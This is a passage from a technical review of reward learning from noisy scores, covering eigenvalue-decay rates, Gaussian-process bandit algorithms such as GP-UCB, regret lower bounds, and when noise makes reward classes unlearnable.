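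Their ridge penalty is J^(−(β+1)), which equals Jτ²/n when J balances the two terms. A Bayesian learner would use this penalty if its prior gave each a_j variance 1/J, as though a reward of length 1 were spread evenly over J directions. In the example with ten directions, the penalty shrinks the estimate in the first direction by 1% and the estimate in the tenth by half. The method doesn't depend on this shrinkage, since a learner that used plain averages in the J directions and zero elsewhere would satisfy the same bound.

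The learner needs a rough idea of β and τ to choose J. If β is 0.75, the error bound is smallest at about 20 directions, where it is 0.15. A learner that wrongly assumed β = 2 would explore only 10 directions, which raises the bound by about 30%, to 0.19. The opposite mistake, exploring 20 directions when β is 2, doubles the bound from 0.02 to 0.04.

With exponential decay, J grows only with the logarithm of the budget. If ζ_j = e^(−j) and the effective query count is 10,000, about seven directions are needed and the squared error is about 0.006. In general, the squared error is of order (τ²/n)(log(n/τ²))², which is nearly as good as with a small fixed number of features.

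A human expert asked to score one policy 250 times would remember it, so the errors would no longer be independent. Because only the covariance matters, the learner can avoid most of this repetition if its policies fill the ball. With ten directions, it can submit policies in which each of the ten entries is either 1/√10 or −1/√10. Scoring all 1,024 such policies equally often gives the same covariance as scoring the ten single directions.

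### How fast the excess risk falls

The bound on D² leads to two different rates for the excess risk. For general sets of policies, Theorem 1 bounds the excess risk by 2D, so the rate is the square root of the one above:

(τ²/n)^(β/(2(β+2))).

With ten directions and a squared error of 0.02, the bound is 0.28.

If the policies fill the whole unit ball, a small error in the direction of the plug-in policy costs only its square, as in the finite-dimensional case. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the excess risk is then at most

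D² / (2 × predicted value of the plug-in policy).

If the predicted value is 1, a squared error of 0.02 means an excess risk of at most 0.01. The excess risk falls at the rate (τ²/n)^(β/(β+2)), without the square root.

The next table shows how many times as many scores the learner needs to halve these rates, ignoring constants.

| Decay β | Unit ball | General policy set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12.7 | 161 |
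| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Very large | 2 | 4 |

The last row agrees with the finite-dimensional results, where the excess risk falls like 1/n on a ball and like 1/√n for the worst arrangement of policies.

The bound for the ball, which gives the faster rate, divides by the predicted value, so it is weak when even the best policy is worth little. Suppose the learner queries ten directions with β = 2, and the true reward lies entirely in the eleventh. Every score is then pure noise. The plug-in policy lies within the first ten directions and earns nothing, while the best policy earns √ζ₁₁ = 1/11. The excess risk is 0.09, nine times the 0.01 above. For a reward just outside the explored directions, the excess risk is in general about J^(−β/2), the slower rate, even though the policies fill the ball. For any fixed reward with some value, the learner eventually reaches the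 directions that matter, and the faster rate holds from then on, but the number of scores this takes has no upper limit that applies to all rewards.

Choosing queries more cleverly can't avoid this problem. Bhatia and colleagues prove no lower bounds, but the reasoning used for the finite-dimensional ball gives one. Let J be (n/τ²)^(1/(β+2)) again, and suppose the reward is spread at random over directions J + 1 to 2J. Each direction's contribution to the value, √ζ_j a_j, then has a typical square of J^(−β)/J, up to a constant. Even a learner that knew which directions to query could give each only n/J scores, so its averages would have variance τ²J/n, which is also J^(−β)/J. Because the signal and noise are equally large, the learner misses a fixed fraction of the available value, so its excess risk is of order J^(−β/2). The earlier argument about the trace of the posterior covariance extends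 this to adaptive learners. The slower rate is therefore the best possible on the ball for the worst reward of norm 1, up to a constant.

Other lower bounds concern cumulative regret. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove that for a finite set of options, the regret over T queries is at least of order τ√(Td), where d is the effective dimension. Bhatia and colleagues relate regret to excess risk. If a fixed plan has an excess risk of n^(−α), a learner that explores for a while and then keeps using the plug-in policy can achieve regret of order T^(1/(1+α)). When each available policy lies along a single direction, d grows like T^(1/(β+1)), and the two results imply that α can't exceed β/(β+2) for all rewards at once. So even with this simple set of policies, no fixed plan can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than the unit-ball rate.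 *Contextual Online Decision Making with Infinite-Dimensional Functional Regression* (2025) also derives a regret bound that depends on eigenvalue decay, for a related problem in which the learner makes decisions after estimating an infinite-dimensional function. Its authors suspect that their rate is not the best possible.

### Policy sets without the right queries

The plan requires policies that point along the top directions. For general policy sets, Bhatia and colleagues assume that the set contains such a policy, not too short, for each direction the learner queries. If the longest policy in a direction has length one half, its scores carry half the signal, so the learner needs four times as many scores.

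Real sets of policies often violate this assumption. In the two-state process, for instance, no policy's occupancy is entirely on staying in B, because the agent starts in A and has to move first. A learner can sometimes get around this by scoring two policies whose difference points in the right direction and subtracting one score from the other, which adds noise. Bhatia and colleagues mention that the assumption can be relaxed, for example by enlarging the set to include mixtures of its policies, but they leave open what can be guaranteed without it.

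An expert may also find it hard to score policies chosen for their mathematical properties. A robot arm that follows a single basis function might just wave back and forth, which has no obvious score. The expert's errors on such policies could well be larger than on ordinary attempts at the task, but the theory assumes the same τ for every policy.

### Larger classes of policies and rewards

Suppose the policy eigenvalues fall like j^(−β_π), the reward eigenvalues like j^(−β_r), and the factors ν_j of the map like j^(−β_M). The definition of ζ_j then gives

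β = β_π + 2β_M − β_r.

The paper counts β_M only once, but ζ_j contains the square of ν_j.

A larger class of policies has a smaller β_π, which lowers β and slows learning. This is expected, since the learner has more policies to search. Much more surprisingly, a larger class of rewards speeds up learning, because its smaller β_r raises β. Bhatia and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although they mistakenly describe the larger class as having the larger β_r.

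Let β_π = 1.75 and β_r = 1, and let M leave all coefficients unchanged. Then β is 0.75, and halving the rate on the unit ball takes 12.7 times as many scores. If the reward class grows until β_r is 0.5, β rises to 1.25 and the factor falls to about 6. If the policy class grows instead, until β_π is 1.25, β falls to 0.25 and the factor rises to 512. Once β reaches zero, the guarantee no longer holds, because later directions matter as much as the first.

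Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is that more of the rewards in a larger class have similar best policies. This comes about through the normalisation, because the inner product in the reward space divides by μ_r,j, and enlarging the class raises μ_r,j for the later directions. In the example, a policy's coefficient on direction 100 is at most 0.018. Under a reward of norm 1, that coefficient can change the policy's value by up to 0.18 with β_r = 1, but by at most 0.056 with β_r = 0.5. The later directions matter less in the larger class, so the learner can leave more of them unexplored.

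However, this compares two classes while holding M fixed, and in many problems M changes with the reward class. Take the ordinary definition of value as the total reward over the situations a policy visits, and let π_j be the coefficients of its visit frequencies in the same basis. The value is then simply Σ r_j π_j. To get this from an inner product that divides by μ_r,j, M has to multiply each coefficient by μ_r,j. So ν_j = μ_r,j, which gives ζ_j = μ_π,j μ_r,j and

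β = β_π + β_r.

Under this definition, a larger reward class makes learning slower. With β_π = 1.75, halving the rate takes 3.3 times as many scores when β_r = 1, and 3.7 times as many when β_r = 0.5, which gives a larger class. A designer who is unsure what people care about, and so allows for a wider range of rewards, is probably closer to the second case and needs more scores, though not many more in this example.

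### A simulation with a known answer

Bhatia and colleagues tested the predicted rate on artificial rewards. They used the eigenvalues from the example above, j^(−1.75) for policies and j^(−1) for rewards, with M as the identity, so β was 0.75. The noise variance was 0.01, and they averaged each result over ten runs. As the number of queries increased from 256 to 4,096, the excess risk fell roughly like n^(−0.28), close to the n^(−0.27) predicted for the unit ball. Over this range, the fitted rate reduces the risk to 46% of its initial level, compared with 47% for the predicted rate and 69% for the slower rate for general policy sets.

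They also varied the number of dimensions from 32 to 8,192, using four different numbers of queries. The excess risk levelled off as the dimension grew, and it settled at a lower value when the learner had more queries. This supports the claim that the guarantees do not depend on the dimension, since otherwise the risk would have kept rising.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the close match in the exponent may mean their bound is the best possible. The evidence for that is weak, because they report a fitted exponent for only one value of β and drew each true reward at random from the unit ball. In many dimensions, such a draw spreads the reward thinly over all directions, so the simulation shows the average case, not the worst case. A reward placed just beyond the explored directions would have given the slower rate.

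### Learning without knowing the map

The simulation had no human scorers and no dynamics to learn. In a real task, M may be unknown because the dynamics are unknown. The learner can usually estimate M by running policies on the robot, which takes time but requires no scores from the expert. An error in M would resemble the error from slightly wrong features in the linear case, which repeated scoring of the same policies does not remove.

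Pavlovic and colleagues study a learner that must learn the dynamics as well as the reward, and that models both with kernels. It also gets weaker feedback, because in each round it runs two policies from the same starting state and learns only which run the judge preferred. It can use these answers to choose which policies to run next. Their method is the first for this problem that both runs in polynomial time and provably brings the average regret to zero for all Matérn kernels.

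The guarantee still depends heavily on how fast the eigenvalues decay. If they fall like j^(−b), the bound on the average regret over K rounds falls like K^(−(b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1))), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about ten times as many comparisons when b = 6 and about 4,000 times as many when b = 2, the value for the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and five inputs. These are upper bounds, so the method may do better in practice.

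## A smooth function on a region: fixed or adaptive queries

When a policy has only a few adjustable settings, the learner looks for the maximum of an unknown function f on a region. Each query returns f(x) plus noise at a point x the learner chooses. This is called the kernel bandit or Gaussian process bandit problem. Here f may have many peaks, whereas Loginov and colleagues assumed only one. The learner knows only that the norm of f, for a known kernel, is at most some number B.

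The example in what follows has two settings and a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν = 2.5.

### How GP-UCB chooses a query

Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm for this problem in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009). Its name, GP-UCB, stands for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives every point a posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
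2. Submit the point with the highest upper bound μ(x) + wσ(x), where the width w is a number set in advance.
3. Add the new score to the data.

With w = 2, for instance, a well-explored point with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05 has an upper bound of 0.7. A point with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2 has an upper bound of 0.8, so the algorithm queries that one. If the score is low, the bound falls and the algorithm queries another point.

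Suppose w is large enough that f(x) lies within wσ(x) of μ(x) everywhere. The algorithm chooses the point x_t with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least the upper bound of the best point, which is at least the best point's value. The upper bound at x_t exceeds f(x_t) by at most 2wσ(x_t), so f(x_t) is at most 2wσ(x_t) below the best value.

To add up these losses, Srinivas and colleagues used information. A score at x_t conveys ½ log(1 + σ(x_t)²/τ²), the formula used earlier for a single policy. The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest total that any T queries can convey. Since σ never exceeds 1, each σ² is at most a constant times the information in that score, so the σ² of all the queries add up to at most a constant times γ_T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the sum of the σ to the order of √(Tγ_T), and the cumulative regret to the order of

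w√(Tγ_T).

For Matérn kernels with d settings, γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), and Ma and Scarlett cite a 2026 proof that this order is exact. In the example it is T^(2/7), so a hundred times as many queries can give only 3.7 times as much information. The standard analysis needs a width w of order √γ_T, which makes the regret bound γ_T√T.

### A fixed design, then commitment

Bhatia and colleagues treated this task as a special case of their own framework. They place N grid points so that every point of the region is close to one of them. The reward is the list r of the N values of f, and the policy for a grid point x is that point's row k_x in the matrix K of kernel values between grid points. Since K⁻¹k_x is a list with a 1 at x and zeros elsewhere,

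rᵀK⁻¹k_x = f(x).

The value is therefore linear in the policy even though f is not linear in x. The ζ_j, which measure how much each direction can matter, are now the eigenvalues of K. In the example, they decay like j^(−3.5).

Up to constants, their bound on the excess risk after n queries is then

N^(2/11) n^(−7/22) + N^(−1/4),

plus a smaller term. The first part is the estimation error of their top-J strategy, which grows with the number of grid points. The second is the loss from considering only grid points. The two parts balance when N is of order n^(14/19), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−7/38).

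A learner that explores first and then repeats the plug-in choice has cumulative regret of order T^(38/45). This follows from the rule that converts an excess risk of n^(−α) into a regret of T^(1/(1+α)).

The top-J strategy scores policies along the eigenvectors of K, each of which generally spreads over many grid points. The oracle in this problem scores one point at a time, so the general theorem's assumption fails for single points, and this step of the argument needs more support.

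Another fixed design avoids the difficulty and has a better rate. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) analyses maximum variance reduction, which queries the point with the largest σ(x) at each step and, at the end, chooses the point with the highest posterior mean. The posterior variance does not depend on the scores, so the learner can plan every query in advance.

Each query goes to the point with the highest variance, and further queries never increase the variance at any point. So after n queries, the variance at every point is at most the average variance of the queried points just before their queries, which is of order γ_n/n. Because the choice of queries does not depend on the errors in the scores, a width w that grows only logarithmically is enough. The posterior mean is then within about √(γ_n/n) of f everywhere, and the excess risk is of the same order.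 In the example, this is n^(−5/14), and exploring this way before committing gives regret of order T^(14/19).

### Seven guarantees for one example

Bhatia and colleagues compared their regret bound with those of several adaptive algorithms. The table evaluates four of the bounds they compared for the example and adds three other guarantees. The last column shows how much of the average regret per query remains when the number of queries rises a hundredfold, ignoring constants and logarithms.

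| Method | Exponent of T | Average regret remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB, 2010 bound on γ_T | 23/22 ≈ 1.05 | no guarantee |
| Fixed design of Bhatia and colleagues | 38/45 ≈ 0.84 | 49% |
| GP-UCB, newer bound on γ_T | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 | 37% |
| Maximum variance reduction, then commitment | 14/19 ≈ 0.74 | 30% |
| π-GP-UCB | 19/26 ≈ 0.73 | 29% |
| GP-UCB, penalty that grows with T | 13/18 ≈ 0.72 | 28% |
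| SupKernelUCB | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 | 19% |

A regret bound with an exponent of T above 1 guarantees nothing, because even a learner that always chooses badly has regret of order T. π-GP-UCB divides the region into parts. SupKernelUCB collects its scores in stages so it can use the narrow confidence intervals of a fixed design. SupKernelUCB has the best rate here, but Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas call it computationally cumbersome in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023).

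The first row is out of date because it uses the original bound on the information gain, which is T^(6/11) in the example. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) had already lowered this to T^(2/7), up to logarithms. Bhatia and colleagues used the newer bound for SupKernelUCB but not for GP-UCB. With the newer bound, the standard analysis of GP-UCB gives an exponent of 11/14, which is better than the exponent for their fixed design.

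Whitehouse and colleagues then improved the analysis further by changing one setting. The formulas for μ and σ contain the noise variance τ², which acts as the penalty in ridge regression. They replaced it with a penalty ρ that grows with the planned number of queries, as if the scores were noisier than they are. Their regret bound is of order

γ_T(ρ)√T + √(ργ_T(ρ)T),

where γ_T(ρ) is the information gain computed with ρ in place of τ². The first term comes from noise and the second from the bias that the penalty causes. In the example γ_T(ρ) is about (T/ρ)^(2/7), so a larger penalty reduces the first term but increases the second. They are equal at ρ = T^(2/9), and both are then T^(13/18). Comparing the general formulas shows that this guarantee beats the one for the fixed design of Bhatia and colleagues for every ν above ½ and any number of settings.

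### A better algorithm or a better analysis?

In section 4.3 of their paper, Bhatia and colleagues compare their method with GP-UCB for policies that fill a ball, with ζ_j decaying like j^(−β). They acknowledge that they are comparing upper bounds, but believe that their advantage is "due to a better algorithm and not an analysis gap". They give GP-UCB's rate as n^(−(β−1)/(2(β+1))) and their own as n^(−β/(β+1)), but the second rate misquotes their Corollary 1, which proves n^(−β/(β+2)). For β = 2, this makes their exponent 1/2 instead of 2/3, which is still far better than GP-UCB's 1/6.

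However, the 1/6 again comes from the older analysis with a constant penalty. On the ball, γ_T(ρ) is of order (T/ρ)^(1/(β+1)). Putting this into the bound of Whitehouse and colleagues, with ρ = T^(1/(β+2)), gives an average regret of order

T^(−β/(2(β+2))),

or an exponent of 1/4 for β = 2. Bhatia and colleagues prove exactly this rate for general policy sets, and even on the ball no learner can improve on it for the worst reward. Their faster exponent of 1/2 applies only when the reward has some value in the directions they explored. It also measures excess risk, while the figure for GP-UCB is an average over all queries, including the exploratory ones. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from a loose analysis of GP-UCB and from comparing different measures.

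GP-UCB can be suboptimal, however. *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (Wang and Zhang, 2023, revised 2026) proves a lower bound on the regret of the algorithm itself with Matérn kernels. An earlier version of the paper, *Regret Optimality of GP-UCB* (Wang, Zhang and Zou, 2023), had argued that the algorithm was optimal.

The proof hides one small bump among many places where a bump could be. A wide confidence bound makes GP-UCB keep returning to the empty places until σ is very small there. If L = ρw² grows with T, the regret is at least of order

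T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) × L^(ν/(2ν+d)).

In the example, the usual constant penalty gives an exponent of at least 73/98, or about 0.745. The penalty of Whitehouse and colleagues gives exactly 13/18, so a better analysis could improve that guarantee by at most logarithmic factors. The result holds if, with some fixed probability, the estimation error stays below a fixed fraction of wσ(x) at all points and times. A learner that uses a narrower bound, without this safety margin, might do better.

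With more settings, a fixed design can have a better worst-case rate than GP-UCB, and the gap is not due to a loose analysis of GP-UCB. For ν = 2.5 and five settings, maximum variance reduction followed by commitment has an exponent of 0.80. GP-UCB with the growing penalty has an exponent of 0.83, and the lower bound of Wang and Zhang shows that this is its true worst-case rate. The fixed design has the smaller exponent whenever ν is less than the number of settings. The belief of Bhatia and colleagues is therefore correct for some problems, but with a different fixed design from theirs.

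The difficulty for adaptive learners is the width w. Bhatia and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether the confidence intervals for adaptive queries could be narrowed. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that in general they cannot. They constructed a kernel and a rule that chooses each query from the earlier errors. With probability at least 6/11, the resulting estimate at a point fixed before the data arrive is off by at least a constant times √γ_n standard deviations. Their kernel is the sum of a linear and a periodic part, and the question is still open for Matérn kernels. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that the known algorithms with the best rates avoid the problem by working in batches or eliminating points.

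### Finding a bump of unknown location

How well could any learner do, adaptive or not? Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, answered this with functions that are nearly flat apart from one bump. To have an excess risk below e, the learner must find a bump of height 2e. The norm limits how narrow such a bump can be. For a Matérn kernel the smallest possible width is of order (e/B)^(1/ν), so the region has room for about (B/e)^(d/ν) of them side by side. Checking one location takes about τ²/e² scores, because a bump this high changes the score by a multiple of e. The number of queries is therefore at least of order

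(τ²/e²) × (B/e)^(d/ν).

Ignoring constants, the example with B = 1 requires about τ²/e^2.8 queries. For e = 0.01, this is about 100,000 when τ = 0.5 and about 4,000 when τ = 0.1. Halving e takes seven times as many queries. As in the earlier cases, only the effective query count n/τ² matters, and the excess risk can't fall faster than (τ²/n)^(5/14).

The lower bound on cumulative regret is of order

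B^(d/(2ν+d)) × τ^(2ν/(2ν+d)) × T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)),

which is τ^(5/7) T^(9/14) in the example. An expert with half the noise lowers this bound by 39%. SupKernelUCB matches the power of T, up to logarithms.

The squared-exponential kernel, which Daniel and colleagues used for grasping, gives functions so smooth that few narrow bumps fit. The required number of queries is at least of order (τ²/e²)(log(B/e))^(d/2), so halving e multiplies this lower bound by only slightly more than four.

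Scarlett and colleagues bounded average regret, or regret with a constant probability. Cai and Scarlett, in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), used a different proof to get a better dependence on the allowed probability of failure. In 2026, Ma and Scarlett extended the theory beyond particular kernels by proving that regret is at least of order √(Tγ_T/log T) for every non-constant continuous kernel on any closed and bounded region. The best general upper bounds are √(Tγ_T) times logarithmic factors, so the information gain γ_T determines the worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors.

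### When adapting helps

In the worst case, adapting the queries hardly reduces the excess risk. Maximum variance reduction is a fixed design, and its rate of n^(−5/14) in the example matches the lower bound for all learners, including adaptive ones, up to logarithms. Adapting helps little on the bump functions because, until the learner finds the bump, its scores are almost pure noise around a flat function and contain little information about which unexplored place has the bump.

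Trying to perform well during the search may weaken the guarantee for the final choice. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) studies learners that explore on a random share of their queries. If that share stays constant, the bound on excess risk falls like n^(−5/18) in the example. Halving the bound then takes about 12 times as many queries, compared with seven times as many for the fixed design. The paper's bound is tighter when the learner explores on every query, because narrower confidence intervals then apply.

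Cumulative regret is different, since a learner with a fixed design keeps paying for queries in places that its scores have already shown to be poor. But it only has to reconsider its plan a few times. Suppose that it splits its queries into b batches and, after each one, discards the points that now look clearly worse. If the excess risk after n queries is of order n^(−η), the best batch sizes give a regret of order

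T^((1−η)/(1−η^b)).

With η = 5/14, the exponent is 0.737 for two batches, the same as for exploring and then committing. It is 0.674 for three batches, 0.653 for four, and 0.643 for a learner that can adapt without limit. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound of this form. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021) shows that on the order of log log T batches are enough to reach the best rate up to logarithms. An expert could therefore score policies in a few sessions, with no computation needed between individual scores.

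Adaptive queries can help much more when the function is not a worst case. One way to model a typical function is to draw it from the Gaussian process. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that, for such functions, GP-UCB has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if 2ν + d ≤ ν². The example narrowly fails this condition, because 2ν + d is 7 and ν² is 6.25. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) requires only ν > 2, which the example meets.

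The exponent thus drops from the worst-case 9/14 to 1/2, although functions drawn in this way are rougher than those with a bounded norm. It drops because the queries gather around the highest peak, and there is little left to learn within a small neighbourhood. A fixed design cannot concentrate its queries there, because they are chosen before the peak's location is known. Loginov and colleagues found a similar advantage in excess risk for functions with a single peak.

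*Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly-Optimal Regret* reports that with noiseless scores, too, GP-UCB often does better in practice than non-adaptive methods whose worst-case guarantees are nearly optimal.

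## Reward classes that noise makes unlearnable

For linear rewards, accuracy declines smoothly as τ grows, and for smooth functions more noise only increases the number of queries needed. Both results depend on what the learner knows about the reward in advance. Brukhim and colleagues let the reward belong to any known class and found that some classes can be learned from one noiseless score but not from any number of noisy ones.

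The query complexity of a reward class is the number of queries needed to find a near-best policy for every reward in the class. It depends on the tolerated excess risk ε, the allowed probability of failure δ and the noise level τ. If no finite number of queries is enough, the query complexity is infinite and the class is unlearnable. All values lie between 0 and 1.

### A score that names the best policy

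Any class of rewards on K policies can be extended with an informative policy, whose value encodes which of the original K is best. For example, its value could be i/(4K) when policy i is best. A learner with a noiseless oracle can query the informative policy and decode i. If the informative policy might itself be the best, the learner can check with a second query. Two queries are therefore enough, however complicated the original class was.

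*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) had already used such a policy to show a weakness of upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling. Both methods query only policies that might be the best, so they never query one already known to be inferior. They test the others one at a time, which takes about 500 queries on average for 1,000 policies.

In classification, where a learner predicts yes-or-no labels from examples, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension determines whether a class is learnable. It is the largest number of points on which the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of labels. Brukhim and colleagues used the construction to prove that no similar dimension can determine learnability from noiseless policy scores.

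The proof covers every dimension with the "finite character" property, meaning that finitely many points and the patterns of values on them are enough to show that the dimension is at least d. All the standard dimensions in learning theory have this property. The proof starts with a class of dimension at least d and the points that show it. It then picks a policy outside those points and, in each reward function, replaces that policy's value with a code for the best policy. The patterns on the original points stay the same, so the dimension is still at least d, but the learner now needs only two queries. Since d can be arbitrarily large, a large dimension does not imply that learning takes many queries. The argument works even for finite classes, but it requires at least as many possible reward values as policies, so that each policy can have its own code.

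Hanneke and Yang (2023) had found a different obstacle in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*. They constructed an infinite class whose learnability can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory.

### From one query to infinitely many

Suppose there are infinitely many policies, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under reward i, policy i is worth 1, policy 0 is worth 1/(2i), and all the others are worth 0. Without noise, a single score of policy 0 reveals i. Brukhim and colleagues proved that with Gaussian noise of any positive variance, the query complexity is infinite for all ε and δ below one half.

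The codes get closer together as they approach zero. Policy 0 is worth 0.05 if policy 10 is best and about 0.0455 if policy 11 is best. At τ = 1, telling these two cases apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 524,000 scores of policy 0. For policies 100 and 101, it takes 4.4 billion. The learner can't avoid this problem by ignoring the code and testing every policy, because there are infinitely many.

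To prove that nothing else works either, fix the number of queries n and consider only the rewards numbered M to 2M − 1, for some large M. Compare them with a blank reward under which every policy is worth nothing. Under the blank reward, the learner has only n queries and one final choice to spread over M candidates. Some candidate j therefore receives at most 3n/M queries on average and is the final choice with probability at most 3/M. Switching from the blank reward to reward j changes only two values: policy 0 rises to at most 1/(2M), and policy j rises to 1. By the divergence formula for Gaussian scores, the total divergence is at most

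n/(8M²τ²) + 3n/(2Mτ²).

Both terms approach zero as M grows, so the learner's scores under reward j look almost exactly like pure noise, and the learner almost never chooses policy j. With a million queries, τ = 0.1 and M equal to ten billion, the divergence is about 0.015. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability changes by more than the square root of half the divergence, so the learner finds policy j less than 9% of the time.

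A learner without a fixed budget can still learn each reward in this class. It can test policies 1, 2, 3 and so on, requiring stronger evidence from each than from the last, and it will eventually reach the best one. Noise only rules out a fixed budget that works for every reward in the class.

### How little noise is harmless

A class with finitely many policies is always learnable, because the learner can score each policy many times. The amount of noise the learner can tolerate without extra queries depends on the class.

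Suppose an algorithm succeeds with Q noiseless queries and an error probability of δ'. Let g be the smallest difference between two values that a queried policy could have, given the earlier scores. A learner with a noisy oracle can round each score to the nearest possible value and proceed as if the scores were exact. Rounding fails only if the noise exceeds g/2. Brukhim and colleagues conclude that for finite classes the learner needs no more than Q queries to reach a slightly larger error probability δ, provided that

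τ² < g² / (4 ln(2Q/(δ − δ'))).

The bound on Gaussian errors cited in the proof requires an 8 in place of the 4. For the code i/(4K) with 100 policies, g is 0.0025. If δ is 25% and δ' is zero, the corrected condition allows τ up to about 0.0006. The true limit, calculated directly, is near 0.0011, so even very small errors make one score insufficient.

Brukhim and colleagues also studied this code at higher noise levels, with the best policy worth 1 and the other K − 1 worth one half. The learner does best to estimate the code roughly and then test the policies that remain. After m scores of the informative policy, its value is known to within about τ/√m, which leaves around 8Kτ/√m candidates. When τ is about 1 or more, testing each candidate takes on the order of τ² scores. The total, m + 8Kτ³/√m, is smallest when m is of order K^(2/3)τ², and the total is then of the same order. They proved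 that no algorithm can improve on this order, and their upper bound is larger by a factor of (log K)^(2/3). For a million policies and τ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means 10,000 queries, compared with a million to test every policy and a trillion to determine the code exactly.

In their theorem, these bounds extend down to τ² of order K^(−2/3), and one query is enough once τ² is below a constant times (K log K)^(−2/3). The one-query claim cannot be right. For a million policies, the threshold is about τ = 0.004, ignoring the constant. The codes lie between 0 and 0.25, so by the earlier formula for the information in a score, one score conveys at most 4.9 bits, but identifying one policy in a million takes 20 bits. The proof assigns each candidate a number of test scores proportional to τ². This number falls below one when τ is small, but a test takes at least one query. Counting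 whole queries gives a total of order (Kτ)^(2/3) for τ between 1/K and 1. One query is therefore enough only when τ is of order 1/K, which agrees with the rounding argument.

### The generalized maximin volume

When the noise is about as large as the range of the rewards, a simple quantity does determine which classes are learnable. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, call it the generalized maximin volume. Imagine a learner that must pick a policy at random without seeing any scores. It chooses the probabilities p, and then an opponent chooses the worst reward r in the class. The volume is the best chance of success that the learner can guarantee:

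γ(ε) = sup over p of inf over r of Pr(π has excess risk at most ε under r).

With K policies, of which any one may be the only good one, γ is 1/K. For the infinite list it is zero, because any choice of probabilities makes some policies as unlikely as one likes. A class is learnable under this much noise exactly when γ(ε) is above zero for every ε above zero. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of queries lies between

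log(1/γ(ε)) and 1/(γ(ε/2) ε²).

The upper bound comes from a crude method. The learner draws a small multiple of 1/γ(ε/2) policies at random, so that at least one probably has excess risk below ε/2. It then scores each policy about 1/ε² times and chooses the one with the highest average score.

*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026), a follow-up, gives a short argument for the lower bound. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, and a policy's value is its chance of scoring 1. Suppose also that an algorithm finds a near-best policy at least half the time after T queries. If coin tosses replace the oracle's scores, then with probability 2^(−T) they match the scores the oracle would have given, whatever the reward is. The algorithm therefore finds a near-best policy with probability at least 2^(−T−1) without any information about the reward.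 So γ is at least 2^(−T−1), which means T is at least log₂(1/γ) − 1. For a million policies, that is 19 queries.

The two bounds are exponentially far apart, and better proofs could not close the gap, because classes with the same volume can require exponentially different numbers of queries. If a million policies have nothing in common, the learner has to test them all. If 20 additional policies each reveal one binary digit of the best policy's number, the required number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of digits. The volume is one in a million in both cases. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) characterised learnability by the fractional covering number, also with an exponential gap between the bounds. For convex classes of models, it narrowed the gap to a polynomial one by adding a measure of how hard exploration is.

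These results do not contradict the proof that no dimension exists, because that proof concerns noiseless scores. The volume also fails in that setting, since it is zero for the infinite list, which can be learned with one query.

In the 2026 paper, Hanneke and Wang also let the reward change from one query to the next, as it might if an expert's standards drift or several experts take turns. Regret is then measured against the best fixed policy over the whole period. Average regret can fall to zero exactly when the volume stays positive after every weighted average of rewards is added to the class. This can be a much stricter condition. Let the policies be the points between 0 and 1, and let each reward give value 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. A random guess then succeeds half the time. But two such rewards may both give value 1 at only a single point. Their average is 1 at that point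 and one half everywhere else, so a random guess has almost no chance of finding the best policy.

### Few queries but too much computation

A learner may need only two queries but be unable to work out what the second should be. Brukhim and colleagues showed this using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a logical formula made of three-part clauses is true.

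In their class, the value of one policy encodes a formula. Another 2ⁿ policies correspond to the possible assignments, and 2ⁿ more are candidates for the best policy. If the formula has a solution, the policy for the first satisfying assignment has a value that encodes the number of the best policy. The best policy has value 1, and all remaining policies have value 0. For each formula, the class also contains a reward under which only the policy whose value encodes the formula has a nonzero value.

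A learner with unlimited computing time can read the formula with its first query, find the satisfying assignment by trying every possibility, and submit it as its second query. If an algorithm could do this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a power of n, one could use it to solve 3-SAT by answering the query that reads the formula with the formula's code and every other query with zero. The algorithm has almost no chance of guessing the best policy among 2ⁿ candidates, so it must usually submit a satisfying assignment, which is easy to recognise. This would give a fast randomised method for solving 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. It would then follow that RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

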